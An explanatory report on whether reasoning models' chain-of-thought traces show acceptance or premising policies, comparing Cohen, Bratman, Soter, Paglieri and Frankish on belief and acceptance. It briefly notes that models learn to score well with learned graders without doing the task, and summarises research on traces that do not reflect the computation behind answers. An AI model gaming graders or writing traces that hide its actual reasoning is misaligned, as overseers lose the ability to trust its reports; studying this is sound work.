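# Acceptance and Premising Policies in Language Model Reasoning Traces

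## What a reasoning trace is and what is being asked about it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is its reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought. Traces consist largely of assertions. A model may write that a road is closed or that a van leaves at 15:30, and then write further sentences that seem to rest on those claims. A person who worked like this would be relying on the claims as premises, and philosophers have studied what such reliance involves and how it differs from being convinced. Whether a reasoning model does anything comparable depends partly on how these systems work and partly on what counts as relying on a claim.

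"Trace" here means the raw text that a model produces before its answer. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a paper that argues against treating such text as thought, points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the raw traces of their main models. OpenAI's o1 sometimes showed users a cleaned-up summary instead. The question about premises concerns the trace itself, not a summary of it.

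### How a model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this quantity as

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

and give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". Software then selects a token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The text present at any moment is the context, and the dependence of each new token's probabilities on all of that text is called conditioning. The user's prompt is in the context from the start. Everything the model writes joins it there and feeds the next prediction in the same way.

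Suppose someone asks a model whether a van can reach a shop before it closes at 18:00. The model writes "the van leaves at 15:30", adds a two-hour drive, concludes that the van arrives at 17:30 and answers yes. The figure 15:30 is already in the context when the model works out the arrival time. It can be carried into the sum by attention, a component of the network that lets the processing of one token draw on information from others. If the model had written 16:30 instead, the arrival time would be 18:30 and the answer would be no. A different random draw at a single token could reverse the answer, even with the same prompt.

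Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the process to solving a problem on a whiteboard under an odd handicap. Every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you entered the room, and in each interval you may read the board and add one word. Their formal version is short. If Sₖ is the sequence after k steps, M is the model and ⊕ means "append", then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

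and S₀ is the user's input. On this account the tokens are the only thing that carries information from one step to the next. Working systems do store some intermediate results in what engineers call a key-value cache, but the cache only saves time, since the model could recompute its contents from the tokens. If the model is still relying on 15:30 forty lines later, then, whatever makes it do so must lie in the written text or in the fixed weights of the network that reads it.

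Writing also extends what a model can compute. One pass through the network can perform only a limited number of steps in series, and some problems need more. After writing 17:30, the model can read it back and use its next pass to compare it with 18:00.

The text of a reasoning trace need not record the computation, and its words need not do the job they would do for a human reader. Levy and colleagues illustrate both points with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 on its way to 42 needs those numbers, but a reader can't tell from them which rule it applied. A second program could add 10 to every number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would work just as well, but anyone who took its figures at face value would be wrong about every one. It is not known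 how far real models depart from the ordinary meanings of words. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on huge amounts of human text may bias models towards using words more or less as people do.

Conditioning guarantees that "15:30" is among the inputs when the model writes the arrival time, but the figure may not affect what the model writes. If the prompt contained a timetable, the model might take the arrival time straight from there, and would have written 17:30 whatever departure time appeared in the trace. Conditioning is therefore compatible with Millière and Buckner's observation that when a person writes out a proof, each line is a key part of the input to the next, and that this is "not necessarily the case" with reasoning models.

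### What training rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict text. For reasoning models, a central part of later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a reward function scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can check the results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason the method became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026.

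The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an experimental model called R1-Zero, its researchers started from a base model and skipped the usual stage of imitating human examples. One part of the reward checked whether the final answer was correct. The other checked the format, chiefly whether the model had put its reasoning between the designated markers. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and the algorithm gave each attempt i an "advantage", a measure of how it compared with the rest of its group:

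Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 12 of the 16 attempts at a question are correct, then, ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so training encourages a false sentence in a successful trace as much as the true sentences around it.

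The van example shows how coarse this reward is. Suppose the van leaves at 15:45, so the correct answer is yes. A trace that uses 15:45 gives an arrival time of 17:45 and receives the reward, but so does a trace that uses 15:30 and gives 17:30. Only a trace that puts the departure at 16:00 or later, such as the one with 16:30, loses the reward. Over many problems, this still puts some indirect pressure on accuracy, because false premises lead to wrong answers more often than true ones do. But the checker never compares "the van leaves at 15:30" with the timetable, or with what the model would say if asked directly when the van leaves. A trace can therefore be rewarded even if it contains a sentence that is false and that the model does not hold true.

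Traces still grow long under this regime. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its average response grew longer. Both measures jumped when the researchers raised the limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth in length to the model's learning to check its work and explore alternatives, and reports a sudden increase in the word "wait" at points where the model reconsidered a step. If attempts that contain such checking end in correct answers more often, the reward will favour them, even though it does not target checking directly. Kambhampati and colleagues dispute this explanation, arguing that dividing the final reward evenly among all the tokens of an attempt pushes the algorithm towards longer output, whether or not the extra text improves the reasoning. The disagreement affects how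 much credit to give a passage that looks like second thoughts, but on either account traces grow longer without any test of their individual claims.

"Rewards only the final answer" oversimplifies how finished products are trained. DeepSeek trained the released R1 partly on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, and rewarded it for keeping its trace in one language. A separate safety model scored the whole response, including the trace. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a later recipe in which simple rules or test cases check the easy-to-verify tasks, and the model itself grades attempts at the rest against written rubrics. Different length penalties produce modes that reason briefly or at great length. A rubric could in principle penalize a false step. For mathematics, code and logic, though, DeepSeek's researchers had deliberately kept learned graders out of R1's training, including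 graders of individual steps, because models tend to find ways to score well with such graders without doing the task. Google's practice seems broadly similar. According to notes published by AI Engineer on a talk by Google's Jack Rae, Gemini receives positive or negative rewards depending on whether it solves its tasks, and the recipe need not prescribe each intermediate step.

The clearest evidence that a model's trace and answer can be only loosely connected comes from small models whose traces a program can check. Kambhampati and colleagues describe their own group's experiments on networks trained to solve mazes from examples, each with a record of the search that solved it. When the researchers swapped the records between mazes, so that every trace belonged to a different problem, the models trained on them performed as well as those trained on the correct records, or better. Reinforcement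 learning then made the models more accurate, but the validity of their traces remained very low. These networks learned only mazes, so they are a poor guide to what large models usually do, but they show that a model's answers can become more accurate while the statements in its traces remain false.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on its trace. They cut traces off at successive points and made the model reply at once, which this report calls a forced answer. If the model is as likely to give its eventual answer after a few words of trace as after the whole trace, the remaining words made little difference to the answer. In 19 of 40 tasks, reward training reduced the trace's measured influence, and in 18 the influence was close to zero by the end. On such a task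 the van's departure time would be idle, because the model would say yes with or without it. The main results come from a three-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on puzzles that it could often learn to solve without writing anything down. Where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, the trace's influence reliably rose as well. A small set of good worked examples before the reward training also restored the influence, as did an extra reward for traces that affected the answer.

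### Belief, acceptance and supposition

If neither the mechanism nor the reward requires a model to regard its written claims as true, the model may relate to them in some other way. Philosophers distinguish several attitudes a person can take toward a claim. For example, a lawyer may believe, accept or suppose that her client is innocent. She believes it if she regards it as true, typically because the evidence has persuaded her. She accepts it, in L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman's sense, if she adopts a policy of using it as a premise in her work on the case, whatever she privately thinks. She supposes it if she briefly treats it as true to see what would follow, without committing to rely on it afterwards.

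This report's definition of belief follows Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), which lists supposing and acceptance among the attitudes that resemble belief and may differ from it. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line. Keith Frankish, for example, holds that one kind of human belief, which he calls superbelief, is itself a policy of using a claim as a premise.

The lawyer's sentence "my client is innocent" reads the same in all three cases, and so does the model's sentence about the van. One possibility is that in writing "the van leaves at 15:30" the model adopted a policy of using 15:30 wherever the departure time matters to this task, until something gives it reason to stop. The other is that the string "15:30" made the string "17:30" more likely, which made "yes" more likely, and that talk of a policy adds nothing.

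The counterfactual with 16:30 does not prove that the model relies on the departure time it has written. A model with a policy of using whatever departure time it has written would go on to write 18:30 and answer no, but so would a model in which one string merely raises the probability of another.

The fact that a language model only ever predicts tokens does not settle whether it has premising policies. Millière and Buckner call the argument that it does the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete account of what the system does. A network may predict the next token through processes that deserve a richer description, and whether it does has to be investigated. Their point answers a quick argument against premising policies but is not evidence for them. The wording of the trace does not settle the question either. A model may write "let's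 take the departure as 15:30" because people write such things when they work through problems, and Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that much of the human-sounding language in traces is imitation of this sort.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions in a longer example. Suppose the user also wants to know when the driver's shift ends, which also depends on when the van left. A lawyer who has adopted innocence as a premise for the trial uses it in cross-examination as well as in her opening speech. A model with a comparable policy would use 15:30 again for the shift, perhaps several pages later, and would revise both results if a message arrived saying that the van had been held at the depot until 16:15. If the figure had only influenced the next few words, the model might just as easily write a different departure time for the shift and leave the contradiction uncorrected.

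## Cohen and Bratman on believing a claim and accepting it

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in a 1989 article and then at length in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). His example is a lawyer who argues from her client's innocence while privately thinking him guilty. The American philosopher Michael Bratman published his own distinction in 1992, using the same two terms. Both wanted to account for people who reason from a claim without being convinced of it.

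### Cohen's definitions

Cohen defines believing a claim p as a disposition, when the matter comes up, normally to "feel it true that p and false that not-p", whether or not you are willing to act, speak or reason accordingly. To accept p is to have or adopt a policy of using p as a premise for deciding what to do or think in a particular context. Dellsén's *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance* quotes both definitions from Cohen's 1992 book. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* cites Cohen's 1989 wording, which let the policy apply "in some or all contexts".

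Adopting a policy is an act at a particular time, while having one is a lasting state. Cohen's definition covers both, and Alston explains in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* that it should, because an act of acceptance that had no lasting effect would be pointless. If the lawyer tells herself on Monday that her client is innocent and never uses the thought again, she has not accepted it in any meaningful sense.

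Cohen's talk of feeling has caused more trouble. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, admits that he does not see exactly what Cohen means by it. Alston takes it to be a sense of how things are that strikes you without your deciding it. He also thinks it is only one part of belief. Someone who believes that p will also tend to say yes when asked whether p, to draw conclusions from p, to be surprised if p turns out false, and to use p as a premise. Acceptance, for Alston, brings roughly the same tendencies without the feeling. Cohen assigns the use of premises to acceptance alone, so a person who reasons from something she believes also accepts it. If someone relies on a claim, then, Cohen would conclude that she accepts it and may or may not also believe it, while Alston would conclude only that she either believes it or merely accepts it.

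### What the contrasts predict

Cohen treats belief as involuntary and graded, and acceptance as voluntary and all-or-nothing. He also holds that acceptance, unlike belief, is "subjectively closed" under deduction. Each contrast affects how the lawyer should behave if she accepts her client's innocence without believing it. Suppose her credence in his innocence is 0.2.

The lawyer cannot raise that figure by deciding to. Engel remarks that he could not believe his trousers were on fire even for a large sum of money. *Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman, 2005) connects this with how the question whether to believe that p immediately becomes the question whether p is true. Once you have answered that, nothing is left to decide. (The paper uses "acceptance" for every way of regarding a claim as true, including belief and imagination, so its contrast is between believing and assuming.)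 But after the lawyer has made up her mind about the facts, the question whether to accept her client's innocence is still open, because her professional duty also bears on it. She can start using the premise on the day she takes the case and stop when the trial ends, with no change in the evidence or her opinion.

Her freedom to accept a claim has limits. Alston imagines the captain of an American football defence who thinks the other side will probably send its fullback through the middle. Although the captain isn't sure, he can accept that this is the play and line up his men accordingly. Alston thinks he could not accept that the quarterback is about to take the ball and run the wrong way.

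Belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to a feeling of certainty, but acceptance is all or nothing. The lawyer may have a credence of only 0.2 that her client is innocent, but in court she argues without qualification from the premise that the client is innocent. If a new witness lowers her credence to 0.1, she can go on using the premise exactly as before. If the evidence eventually becomes so bad that she advises a guilty plea, she drops the premise entirely.

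A set of claims is closed under deduction if it contains everything that follows from its members. Nobody could work through all the consequences of what she accepts, since there are infinitely many, so the word "subjectively" limits the demand to consequences the person recognises. Suppose the lawyer accepts that her client did not open the safe and that only he or the bookkeeper could have opened it. Once she sees that the bookkeeper must have done it, she has to adopt that as a premise too or give up one of the two claims that led to it.

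Belief works differently if it goes with high confidence, as a calculation of Dellsén's shows. Suppose you believe whatever you give a credence above 0.9, and you give 0.94 to each of two independent claims. You believe both. But your credence that both are true should be

0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.88

which falls below the threshold, so you do not believe the conjunction, although it follows from two things you believe. Small doubts add up. Acceptance carries no number to multiply, and someone who has taken each claim as given has no such reason to hesitate over the two together.

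The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, rests on the same arithmetic. A careful historian has good grounds for every statement in her long book, but also for thinking that it contains a mistake somewhere, and she says so in the preface. Her statements and her admission cannot all be true, yet she seems reasonable. Anyone who requires beliefs to be consistent and closed must tell her to withdraw the admission and expect a flawless book. Dellsén concludes that the requirement applies instead to one kind of acceptance, in which a person treats claims as given while explaining a particular subject. It does not apply to acceptance in storytelling or role-play, for example. The historian can therefore reason from all her claims when she explains European emigration, and admit to an error when she assesses her own reliability.

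Cohen cannot make this reply, because he applies the requirement in every context. So, Dellsén reports, he must deny that an author can rationally admit in her preface that her book contains a mistake. Cohen also holds that no one can knowingly accept inconsistent claims, while Dellsén says only that doing so is a fault. If the lawyer sees that her premises imply the bookkeeper's guilt but still refuses to treat the bookkeeper as the culprit, Dellsén can say that she accepts the premises and is reasoning badly, whereas Cohen has to say that she does not really accept them all. His version makes closure part of what acceptance is, which seems too strong for people, who sometimes see a consequence of their premises and refuse to accept it.

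### Bratman's builder

Bratman's *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), reprinted in *Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1999), starts from his theory of planning. People have little time and need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves, so they make partial plans and fill them in as they go. Someone who plans to build has to work out how to pay for it, and has to rule out options that conflict with the rest of the plan or with what they believe. Beliefs are therefore the ordinary background of planning, but Bratman argues that they are not all of it, because practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another.

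Bratman says belief has four features. First, it does not vary with context. To use Engel's example, it would be absurd to believe on Wednesdays that Hong Kong is a noisy town and not to believe it on Sundays. Second, evidence shapes belief, and third, belief is not under direct voluntary control. Fourth, beliefs should ideally fit together, so that you can combine them into a single consistent view.

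An example from Bratman, which Paglieri quotes at length in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, shows how acceptance can lack all four. A man planning a construction project must decide whether to do all the work at once or in two parts. Each subcontractor can give him only a range of possible costs. He takes it for granted that every cost will be at the top of its range, and on that basis works out whether he has enough money. He would reason differently if someone offered him a bet on the actual total, with the closer guess winning.

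Bratman gives no figures, but it helps to have some. Let the estimates be as follows, and let the man have $52,000.

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | $20,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| Plumber | $10,000 | $13,000 | $16,000 |
| Electrician | $8,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | $38,000 | $48,000 | $58,000 |

He uses $58,000 for planning, finds himself $6,000 short, and splits the project. He says $48,000 for the bet. He may do both on the same afternoon with the same estimates, so the difference comes from the context. He knows the evidence favours the lower figure, but he plans with the higher one because running out of money halfway through would hurt him more than an unnecessary delay. He doesn't have to reconcile the two totals, as he would if he believed both.

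Engel points out that a person's policies of treating things as true must still cohere with one another. If the builder used $58,000 to decide whether to split the work and then went back to $48,000 when arranging a loan for it, he could end up with a plan he cannot pay for. He has to use the same figure for as long as he is planning the project.

Bratman's essay describes five kinds of practical pressure on what a person accepts. One arises when one kind of error would be much worse than another. The others are the need to simplify one's reasoning, the needs of social cooperation, special relations to other people, and the preconditions of doing any practical reasoning at all. As an example of a special relation, a man whose close friend is accused of a terrible crime may take the friend's innocence for granted when deciding whom to invite to dinner, despite strong evidence of guilt, but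 think it wrong to do so if he were on the jury. Preconditions matter for a soldier who writes in a morning letter that he doubts he will live through the day, then plans his tour of the battlefield on the premise that he will be there to carry it out, since he could hardly plan it otherwise. Bratman concedes that the need to simplify does not by itself show that acceptance is distinct from belief. Engel's man who thinks rain very likely, and simply takes it for granted when he picks up his umbrella, has only rounded his high confidence up to certainty.

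### Supposition and pretence

Bratman argues that the builder is doing more than supposing that the costs will be high. If the builder had only supposed it, he would have worked out that he would be $6,000 short and could then have put the thought aside. Instead, he divides the project and hires people accordingly. Dellsén makes the same point with proof by contradiction, where you assume a claim only to show that it leads to absurdity and then discard it.

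Bratman also denies that acceptance is mere pretence. A different builder might complain to his subcontractors about a $58,000 bill in the hope of a discount, while using $48,000 in his own budget. He is only pretending, whereas the builder who accepts the higher figure also uses it in his private planning. For the same reason, Dellsén does not count someone as accepting a claim if she merely happens to act as if it were true. She must be committed to treating it as true whenever she decides what to do or think in the given context.

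Supposing is also much easier than accepting. Soter can suppose that there are angry elephants outside her apartment and trace what would follow. To accept it, she would have to act and direct her attention as if the elephants were there, against everything her senses tell her, and she doubts that anyone could do this. So evidence constrains what we accept, although it does not settle the matter as it does for belief. The further a claim is from what you believe, the more of your thinking you have to change to rely on it.

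Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between acceptance and weaker attitudes. Alston thinks the football captain could adopt a working assumption to line up his defence without accepting it. By that standard, the builder may also have only a working assumption. Cohen's definition is less demanding because it requires only a policy of using the claim as a premise in the relevant context, and it fits Bratman's use of the builder example.

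### Soter on blocking a belief

Cohen and Bratman describe what an accepted claim does in someone's reasoning but say little about how a mind brings this about. Soter tries to explain this. She starts from a difference between the two. Cohen holds that you accept anything you use as a premise, even if you also believe it. Bratman treats belief as the default background, so something unusual happens only when a person departs from it. Soter follows Bratman and asks what the departure involves.

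Her answer is that the person blocks the usual effects of a belief, an operation she calls gating. Suppose you are meeting a friend for lunch who is nearly always late, and you decide to accept that she will be on time. You still believe she will be late, which would normally lead you to leave home late yourself or make other lunch plans in case she doesn't come. You have to notice when the belief is about to influence you, stop it, and reason as if she will be on time. You arrive early, make no backup plan, and avoid thinking about the times she was late.

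Soter regards the ways people redirect their thinking as differing in degree. If you believe that Joe stole some money, you might block that belief and reason as though you had never seen the evidence against him, or you might treat the question of who took it as open. You might go further and reason on the premise that Amy took it, which she calls gating plus substitution.

Gating a belief takes more than adding a premise. If you only added "she will be on time" to what you already believe, your belief that she will be late would still affect your reasoning and plans. You might set out early because of the premise but book another lunch because of the belief, and you could deduce from the two that she will be both on time and late. Gating keeps the belief from competing with the accepted claim. It also has to cover more than explicit inference, because beliefs affect what you notice, what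 you feel like doing and what surprises you, and adding a premise doesn't change those effects.

Acceptance should therefore take effort, and it should slip when the person is tired or busy with something else. It should be harder to keep up across many situations than in one. A father who accepts his child's word about something serious, though he believes the child is lying, will be reminded of that belief throughout his daily life, whereas acceptance during a lunch need last only an hour. People should also succeed at acceptance to varying degrees, which qualifies Cohen's claim that it is all-or-nothing. The lawyer either has the policy of treating her client as innocent or lacks it, but she may carry it out well or badly. Two people could reason and act identically, one because she believes the claim and the other because she accepts it and works to hold back what she believes.

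Soter's evidence comes from psychological research on how people regulate their emotions. James Gross and other psychologists distinguish strategies that stop an emotion from arising, such as avoiding a situation or reinterpreting it, from strategies that control the response once the emotion has arisen. Keeping a straight face at something disgusting is a strategy of the second kind, called suppression. People who do it monitor their faces and voices and hold back their reactions, but they do nothing directly to the disgust. Suppression takes effort and interferes with other demanding tasks. It seems to be more harmful over long periods. Soter cites a 2015 study by Franchow and Suchy that linked reliance on suppression in daily life to poorer general cognitive performance. She proposes that acceptance applies the same mechanisms to beliefs.

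The research on emotion makes Soter's account credible, since it shows that people can leave a mental state in place while blocking much of what it normally causes. But her argument is by analogy, because the experiments concern feelings, mostly their outward expression, and not lawyers or builders reasoning from premises they doubt. An emotion's effects on reasoning matter most for acceptance, but Soter acknowledges that psychologists have paid less attention to suppressing them and that brute suppression may work poorly there. Researchers could test the account directly by asking people to plan from a premise they disbelieve while remembering a string of digits, and counting how often they stop using the premise.

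### Whether beliefs and goals are enough

Paglieri doubts that Bratman's examples call for a separate attitude. The builder thinks that costs could reach the top of the range, though they probably won't. He believes that such an overrun would ruin him, and he wants to avoid ruin. These beliefs and this desire are enough to explain why he splits the project. The man with the accused friend can view the evidence the same way at his desk and in the jury box, but be moved by loyalty at his desk and by the wish for a true verdict in the jury box. Paglieri finds it more natural to say that the builder refuses to run a risk than that he accepts a claim about costs that he does not believe.

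Bratman can agree with much of this. Beliefs and goals explain why the builder adopts the figure of $58,000, and the practical pressures Bratman lists are reasons of that kind. They explain less well why the builder then starts from $58,000, rather than going back to the odds, when he decides how much to borrow or when to book the plumber. Using a flat premise saves him from weighing the probabilities again at each decision, as he would have to if he acted directly on his degrees of belief. Engel reports the standard complaint against that picture of deliberation, that the calculations would become hopelessly complicated.

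The two explanations also predict different behaviour. Suppose a bank offers the builder a cheap emergency loan, so that an overrun would no longer ruin him. If his beliefs and goals guided each choice directly, he should become less cautious in every choice from then on. If he has a policy, he will probably go on budgeting from $58,000 until he thinks to reconsider it.

Paglieri keeps acceptance but redefines it as a conditional disposition. To accept that p is to be ready to act on p if certain circumstances hold, whereas to believe that p is to be ready to act on it whatever the circumstances. He counts acceptance as a basic attitude that cannot be reduced to belief. But he drops the idea that acceptance is something a person takes up, and on his account someone can have the disposition without knowing it. Cohen and Bratman regard accepting as a conscious act, so for them a person who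 always reasoned from the highest estimate without knowing it would have a habit of caution, not a policy.

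## Frankish on belief as a standing policy of using a premise

Cohen and Bratman describe policies of reasoning from a claim, but they say little about what makes a person's mental state a policy rather than a habit. The British philosopher Keith Frankish thinks a person has such a policy if she believes she has committed herself to using the claim as a premise and wants to keep that commitment. He also redraws Cohen's line between acceptance and belief, because he holds that many states we ordinarily call beliefs are policies of this sort.

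### Two kinds of belief

In *Mind and Supermind* (2004), Frankish argues that belief should be divided into two kinds, rejecting philosophers' usual assumption that we attribute the same kind of state whenever we say someone believes something. He compares belief to memory, an everyday concept that psychologists have kept but divided into long-term, short-term, episodic and other kinds.

A basic belief is non-conscious, comes in degrees and needs no language. People form basic beliefs passively, and other animals have them too. Frankish treats a basic belief as a disposition to respond, across many situations, in ways that would be appropriate if the belief were true. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) gives the example of a dehydrated creature near water. If we credit it with a desire to drink and a belief about where the water is, we can predict that it will go there,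 unless it also believes that a predator is waiting. Frankish takes this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by attributing them to it. On this view, a basic belief need not correspond to any separate item in the brain.

A superbelief is conscious, all-or-nothing and usually involves language, and a person can form one deliberately. It also has clearer boundaries than a basic belief, so you can adopt one, recall it next week and drop it the week after without changing your others. We use the word "believes" for both kinds. Someone who walks downstairs in the dark has a basic belief about where the next step is. If she spends an evening with a company's accounts and makes up her mind that it will fail, she has a superbelief.

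### From assent to premises

Frankish's second kind of belief has a precedent in the work of the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who in 1971 compared assenting to a claim to betting on its truth. A gambler has either placed a bet or not, and the bet stands even if his confidence changes. De Sousa thought a person can likewise assent to a claim outright while her credence in it fluctuates.

Dennett built on this in *Brainstorms* (1978) with what he called opinions. Once people have a language, they have a great many sentences to sort into true and false. His example comes from Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, in which a character reads in a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berdichev and repeats it aloud. Dennett never forgot the sentence and would have bet on it in a quiz show, though without much conviction. He thought this attitude quite unlike his perceptual beliefs, which he had never put into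 words. A person could hold the same opinion without knowing who Balzac was. Frankish gives the example that, if asked for a fact about quarks, he would say they have half-integer spin, but he could explain only vaguely what that means.

Opinions of this kind have little effect outside conversation and quizzes, and Frankish complains in *Mind and Supermind* that Dennett treats opinion as "something of a cognitive side-show". Cohen's notion of acceptance gives the attitude a larger role, since a person who accepts a claim uses it to decide what to do or think. Frankish (2004) develops Cohen's idea in *The premising machine* and stresses that accepting something means committing yourself to a policy of action. The actions are mostly mental, such as recalling the claim when it is relevant and drawing conclusions from it.

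Josefa Toribio, in her review of *Mind and Supermind*, thinks that Frankish exaggerates his distance from Dennett, who had also described the conscious mind as a step-by-step system that culture installs in a brain that works quite differently. For her, the main difference is that Frankish adds the skills people use to take attitudes toward their own inner sentences and arrange them into chains of reasoning. This may be a modest change to Dennett's theory, but it matters a good deal for the study of premises, because someone can mark a sentence as true and never infer anything from it.

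### The supermind as a virtual system

Frankish calls the system of premising policies, together with the reasoning people do with them, the supermind. He describes it as virtual, in the computing sense. A virtual machine is a program that works as a computer, with its own files and software, but runs on another computer's circuits. Similarly, the supermind has no separate machinery in the brain. It consists of things that the basic mind leads a person to do.

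Suppose you face a problem that habit does not solve. You put it into words, usually in inner speech, and recall a relevant claim you have accepted. You work out what follows, then accept the conclusion as a further premise or act on it. At each step you have to make choices, for example about which premises to endorse, which method to use and whether to act on the result. You could reason explicitly about some of these choices too, but that reasoning would raise the same choices again. Frankish argues that you eventually have to rely on capacities that are neither conscious nor explicit, so basic beliefs and desires drive the supermind.

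Psychologists who study reasoning often distinguish a fast, automatic System 1 from a slow, serial System 2. Frankish identifies the supermind with System 2, and his two-level account explains why people would have a supermind. Basic processes are quick and good enough for most situations, but when they fail to produce a solution, the supermind can take over. Because its operations are under personal control, people can examine and improve their methods. He compares using language in this way to a general's use of a war game to decide where to put real troops.

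Goals work the same way. A superdesire is a commitment to treat some outcome as a goal in explicit reasoning. Frankish suggests that when we urge a child to decide what she wants, we are urging her to form a superdesire.

### What a superbelief consists in

Frankish's central claim, which he states as an identity in the 2024 essay, is that superbelieving that p just is believing, at the basic level, that you have committed yourself to treating p as a premise. The superbelief is about whatever p concerns, such as the weather or the price of bread, while the basic belief is about the believer's own commitment. The definition is not circular, because the basic belief is about the activity of using p as a premise, not about superbelieving p.

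Philosophers say that one set of facts is realised in another when the second makes the first true. In Frankish's theory, superbeliefs are realised in basic attitudes, and a person's superbeliefs cannot change unless something at the basic level changes too.

*Mind and Supermind* has a slightly richer version that also requires a certain desire. According to Daniel Hutto's 2007 review of the book, the person must be highly confident that she has adopted the policy, and must want to maintain it more than she wants anything that would lead her to break it. The two versions differ in the case of a man who clearly remembers resolving to treat his business partner as honest but has stopped caring about the resolution. He still has the superbelief under the 2024 formula but has lost it under the earlier one. The earlier version seems right here, since he no longer has any tendency to reason from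 the premise.

In both versions, though Frankish's formula does not make this obvious, a person's policy depends on what she now believes about her commitments, which may differ from what she actually did. If she wrongly remembers having made up her mind that p, she will reason from p just as if she had. If she made up her mind but has entirely forgotten it, she no longer has the policy.

The theory also gives an unusual account of why we have authority over our own beliefs. A person who says "I believe that the bridge is safe" may be reporting a fact about herself, as a doctor might report her temperature. When the belief is a superbelief, Frankish thinks she is also committing herself to using that claim as a premise, or renewing an earlier commitment, which gives her statement the kind of authority a sincere promise has.

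### The crackers

Frankish's own illustration is about food. He imagines that he has accepted two premises:

(a) I should avoid foods containing monosodium glutamate.

(b) This brand of crackers contains monosodium glutamate.

He concludes that he should avoid the crackers, and this motivates him to leave them alone. This explanation mentions only premises and a conclusion. The two-level theory adds a second explanation of the same event: he is confident that he has committed himself to (a) and (b), he recognises that together they rule out the crackers, and he wants to keep to his commitments more than he wants to eat. Frankish insists that these explanations do not compete, because they describe one person at two levels of organisation.

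Some invented numbers show how the lower level might work. Say that keeping to his commitments is worth 5 to him, that eating the crackers is worth 2, and that his credence in having made the commitments is 0.99. The expected value of keeping to them is

0.99 × 5 = 4.95

which is well above 2, so he abstains. On a long train journey without lunch, the crackers might be worth 6 to him. Then he eats them, although he has not changed his mind about what they contain or about what he ought to avoid.

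Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, and some have explained it by supposing that one person contains rival agents. Frankish explains it with only a conflict between levels. As Hutto describes the account, the basic desire to stick to a policy loses to a stronger basic desire, so the lapse breaks a commitment but is not irrational at the basic level. Self-deception has a similar explanation. A man may have a policy of assessing evidence only for its truth, but fail to follow it because a stronger basic desire keeps him from facing something he would rather not know.

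Hutto also points out that Frankish doesn't say how confident a person must be that she has the policy. In the lunch example, any credence above 0.4 would keep the man from the crackers, since 0.4 × 5 = 2, but a stronger temptation would require a higher credence. Whether a policy controls what someone does therefore depends on the strength of the competing temptation, which fits Soter's observation that people can carry out an acceptance well or badly.

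### Flat-out belief with a credence below 1

We explain what people do in two ways. We might say that a woman took an umbrella because she thought rain fairly likely, or because she believed it would rain. Frankish (2009), in *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief*, asks how both explanations could be right. If a person's credences and the strengths of her desires already determine what it is rational for her to do, unqualified belief seems to have no role. *Mind and Supermind* calls this the Bayesian challenge, after the theory that treats rational choice as a calculation with probabilities.

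The two-level theory answers it by attaching the numbers to different claims. Suppose the man's credence that the crackers contain monosodium glutamate is 0.95, because he read the label some time ago and recipes change. His credence that he has committed himself to treating them as containing it is 0.99. When he reasons explicitly, he starts from "these crackers contain monosodium glutamate", with no percentage attached. The 0.95 would still affect how he responded to a bet at long odds, just as Bratman's builder gives a different figure for a bet than for his budget. But the flat-out belief is a policy, and it affects what he does through his confidence that he has the policy and his wish to follow it. It need not compete with his credences, because it consists partly of some of them.

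Not every premising policy is a superbelief. In *Superbelief and the supermind*, Frankish (2004) gives the name Ally to the lawyer who doubts her client's innocence, and calls acceptances like hers non-doxastic, meaning that they are not beliefs. Dominic Murphy, in a 2005 review of *Mind and Supermind*, describes superbeliefs as acceptances of claims that the person uses in her reasoning generally and holds with high confidence. Ally meets neither condition, because she relies on her client's innocence only in her work on the case and privately doubts it. The builder with his $58,000 also meets neither. The man with the crackers qualifies if he would rely on premise (b) wherever it came up, whether he was choosing a snack or advising a friend with the same intolerance.

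A reasoning model could therefore have a premising policy without having a superbelief. If it uses 15:30 as the van's departure time throughout one task but would not rely on it elsewhere, it resembles Ally more than the man with the crackers.

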